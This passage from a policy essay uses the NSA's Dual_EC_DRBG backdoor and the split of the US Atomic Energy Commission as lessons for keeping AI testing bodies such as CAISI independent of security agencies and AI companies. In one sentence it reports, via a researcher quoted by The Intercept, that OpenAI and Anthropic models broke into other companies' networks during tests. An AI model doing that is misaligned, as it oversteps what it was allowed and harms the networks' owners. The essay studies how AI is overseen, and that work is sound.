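Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = e·Q. That person can reconstruct s·Q from the output and multiply it by e:

e·(s·Q) = s·(e·Q) = s·P

This gives the next secret number, and with it everything the generator will produce afterwards. The output leaves out too few digits to prevent this. In the 256-bit version it leaves out 16 bits, so the attacker has at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities to check, which takes a computer very little time.

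The NSA supplied the method and the recommended values of P and Q. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor of this kind. NIST published the method in 2006 as one of four in a standard, although researchers had already found two faults in it:

- In 2005, members of a committee working on a related industry standard learned that a trapdoor was possible.
- In 2006, researchers showed that the output was not quite random. Discarding more of the digits would have fixed this and also made the trapdoor impractical, but the NSA said that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

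Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, gives an insider's account of why NIST gave way to the NSA. NIST relied on the NSA because it lacked its own experts on this kind of mathematics, and the small group writing the standard played down outside criticism. The Defense Department was also already using the method, and NIST cited this to the visiting committee as a reason for not changing the civilian standard further. An AI tester could face the same argument about a model that the armed forces already rely on.

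NIST staff told the committee that they had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" They should have asked whether to include a method that could have one, a question they could have answered without judging the NSA's honesty.

The flawed method was still in place in 2013, when newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to report that the NSA had weakened encryption standards. Within days, NIST told people to stop using the method, and it removed it seven months later. More than 50 products that NIST had validated included the method, although many may never have used it.

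### What NIST changed

The visiting committee recommended that NIST be free to ask the NSA for advice but also able to assess and reject it. NIST (2015) responded with revised procedures. It promised to name NSA co-authors, publish comments on draft standards and answer each one in public. It also planned to hire more cryptographers. Kelsey thought the new procedures might help but were "mostly" not enough without more expertise and a change of culture.

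NIST recovered from the scandal. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) found that it remained a largely trusted source of international standards, partly because it had already worked openly with academic cryptographers for about fifteen years. It also helped that no other body could take its place. CAISI has neither advantage, since it is only a few years old and other countries have their own testing bodies. The June 2026 order also reverses the visiting committee's principle, because the NSA now helps make the decision and NIST advises.

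Secrecy can do harm even when the agency has done nothing wrong. The NSA also supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, for a set of curves that NIST published in 2000, but it didn't explain where the seeds came from. Some people suspected that it had tried huge numbers of seeds until it found a curve that only it could break. In 2014, NIST still couldn't tell the visiting committee how many seeds the NSA had tried.

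In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* traced the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves to clock readings. Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) reproduced the result and explained that an ordinary random number generator had produced the seeds, starting from the time of day. This procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA supplied, and the rule for choosing among them is still unknown. But the finding makes a back door in these curves much less plausible. A short note describing the procedure in 2000 could have prevented a quarter of a century of suspicion.

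### Splitting promoter from regulator

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote civilian nuclear power and license the reactors while continuing to make nuclear weapons. Its safety staff got much of their research from the division that developed reactors. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the Commission's own laboratories expressed doubts about its safety rules. The Commission had previously played down these doubts.

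Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act moved licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission with its own research office. Promoting nuclear power and nuclear weapons work became the job of an agency that was later absorbed into the Department of Energy.

The split removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but not the habits that went with it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience first.

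Most weapons plants remained outside the new regulator's authority, and some of the worst failures happened there. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs, and its former operator later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Congress had created a safety board for military nuclear sites in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations. The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap by exempting the users best able to keep their mistakes secret.

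A similar split in AI would take the NSA and the CDAO out of decisions about which models are dangerous, and would end CAISI's role as the industry's contact point. The split alone would not make CAISI powerful, because a company can release a model in the United States whatever CAISI finds, while running a reactor requires a licence from the nuclear regulator.

### Asking the companies about their own risks

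The Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff relied on reactor builders for information, and the Pentagon now relies on AI companies for some of its information about AI risks. Its 2025 contracts with the four AI companies require "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to The Intercept. The companies must predict the dangers their next models might bring. According to the contracts, the companies have advanced methods for this, and their forecasts can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

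Heidy Khlaaf, an AI Now researcher and former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that such forecasts have so far come with little evidence and tend to emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or human extinction. A forecast that China will soon have a dangerous model, for example, is also a reason to buy an American one. Khlaaf also questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to design safeguards after their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. She wants independent assessors to judge the risks instead.

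Governments still have good reason to ask the companies, which see a model's abilities months before anyone else and know what they plan to train next. Companies can also have reasons to report bad news, because they may lose a customer's trust if a danger they failed to mention turns up later.

Khlaaf's objection is much stronger if the forecasts replace independent tests than if they are one source among several. The published contract terms don't show which is the case. They give the customer access to the forecasts, but The Intercept mentions no duty to share them with CAISI or the public.

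Someone outside the companies could at least keep score. Suppose a company gives a 10% chance that its next model will be able to break into a corporate network unaided, and an outside assessor says 60%. If the model can do it, their squared errors are

company: (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81

assessor: (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16

A single forecast proves little, but a few dozen would show whether a company regularly understates the risks of its own products or exaggerates risks that help it make sales.

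### Which safeguards have worked?

A separate budget helps a regulator stay independent only if it pays for expertise. NIST had its own budget and belonged to a different department from the NSA, but it deferred to the NSA on Dual_EC_DRBG because nobody at NIST could argue with the NSA's mathematicians. The nuclear regulator's research office gave it a more useful kind of independence, since the office's staff could commission their own studies. The British institute is in a fairly strong position by this standard, because it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. It can therefore run many tests without borrowing staff or computing power from GCHQ or the companies.

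Publishing a standard helps outsiders find its faults but does little to get them fixed. Outsiders found the faults in Dual_EC_DRBG because its design was public. But Project Bullrun, a site run by researchers who study the back door, points out that the standards bodies did not withdraw it after cryptographers objected in 2006 and 2007. A duty to publish therefore needs to come with a duty to respond to objections, which NIST accepted only after the scandal.

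Some AI tests have to stay secret, because a list of questions about nerve agents could help someone make them. A testing body could still publish how many models it tested, how many crossed the threshold, who made the decision and whether any of its experts disagreed. CAISI's recent silence shows that publication can easily stop when it depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge.

Fixed terms have a weaker record. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve for five years, and the law allows the president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. President Trump still dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, about four years before his term ended. A fixed term might still discourage a president who cares about the political consequences from dismissing a regulator. It would not have kept CAISI's director from resigning, though a permanent post with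 legal protection might attract people who would stay longer.

Outside review worked well at NIST, but it began only after the leak. The visiting committee's seven experts included critics of the standard's design, and their individual reports were blunt about NIST's mistakes. However, the review depended on the NSA, which had to clear its correspondence with NIST for release and sent nobody to the main meeting. A standing panel with its own clearances and a right to see documents could have acted in 2007.

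The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would check the NSA's standards for testing models. These centres can't take money from AI developers, so they would be fairly safe from capture by them. They would be less protected from subordination to security agencies, because the centres the Federation names already work for the Defense Department. An assessor with both security clearances and a civilian sponsor would be better. The Energy Department's laboratories come closer to that, although several of them design nuclear weapons.

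Courts have sometimes forced security-minded agencies to change course. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to properly consider the environmental damage that new reactors might cause. In August 2026 a judge ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic, although an appeals court later upheld a parallel measure. The Intercept's lawsuit made the risk-forecasting terms public more than a year after the companies signed them.

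However, a court can step in only if someone has the right to sue and there is a legal duty to enforce, and voluntary, classified testing provides little of either. If the NSA let a dangerous model pass because the Pentagon wanted it, the company would have no reason to complain, and the people at risk probably wouldn't know. Congress could change this by writing the testing body's duties into law, including a duty to publish its decisions, so that a court could review a failure to carry them out.
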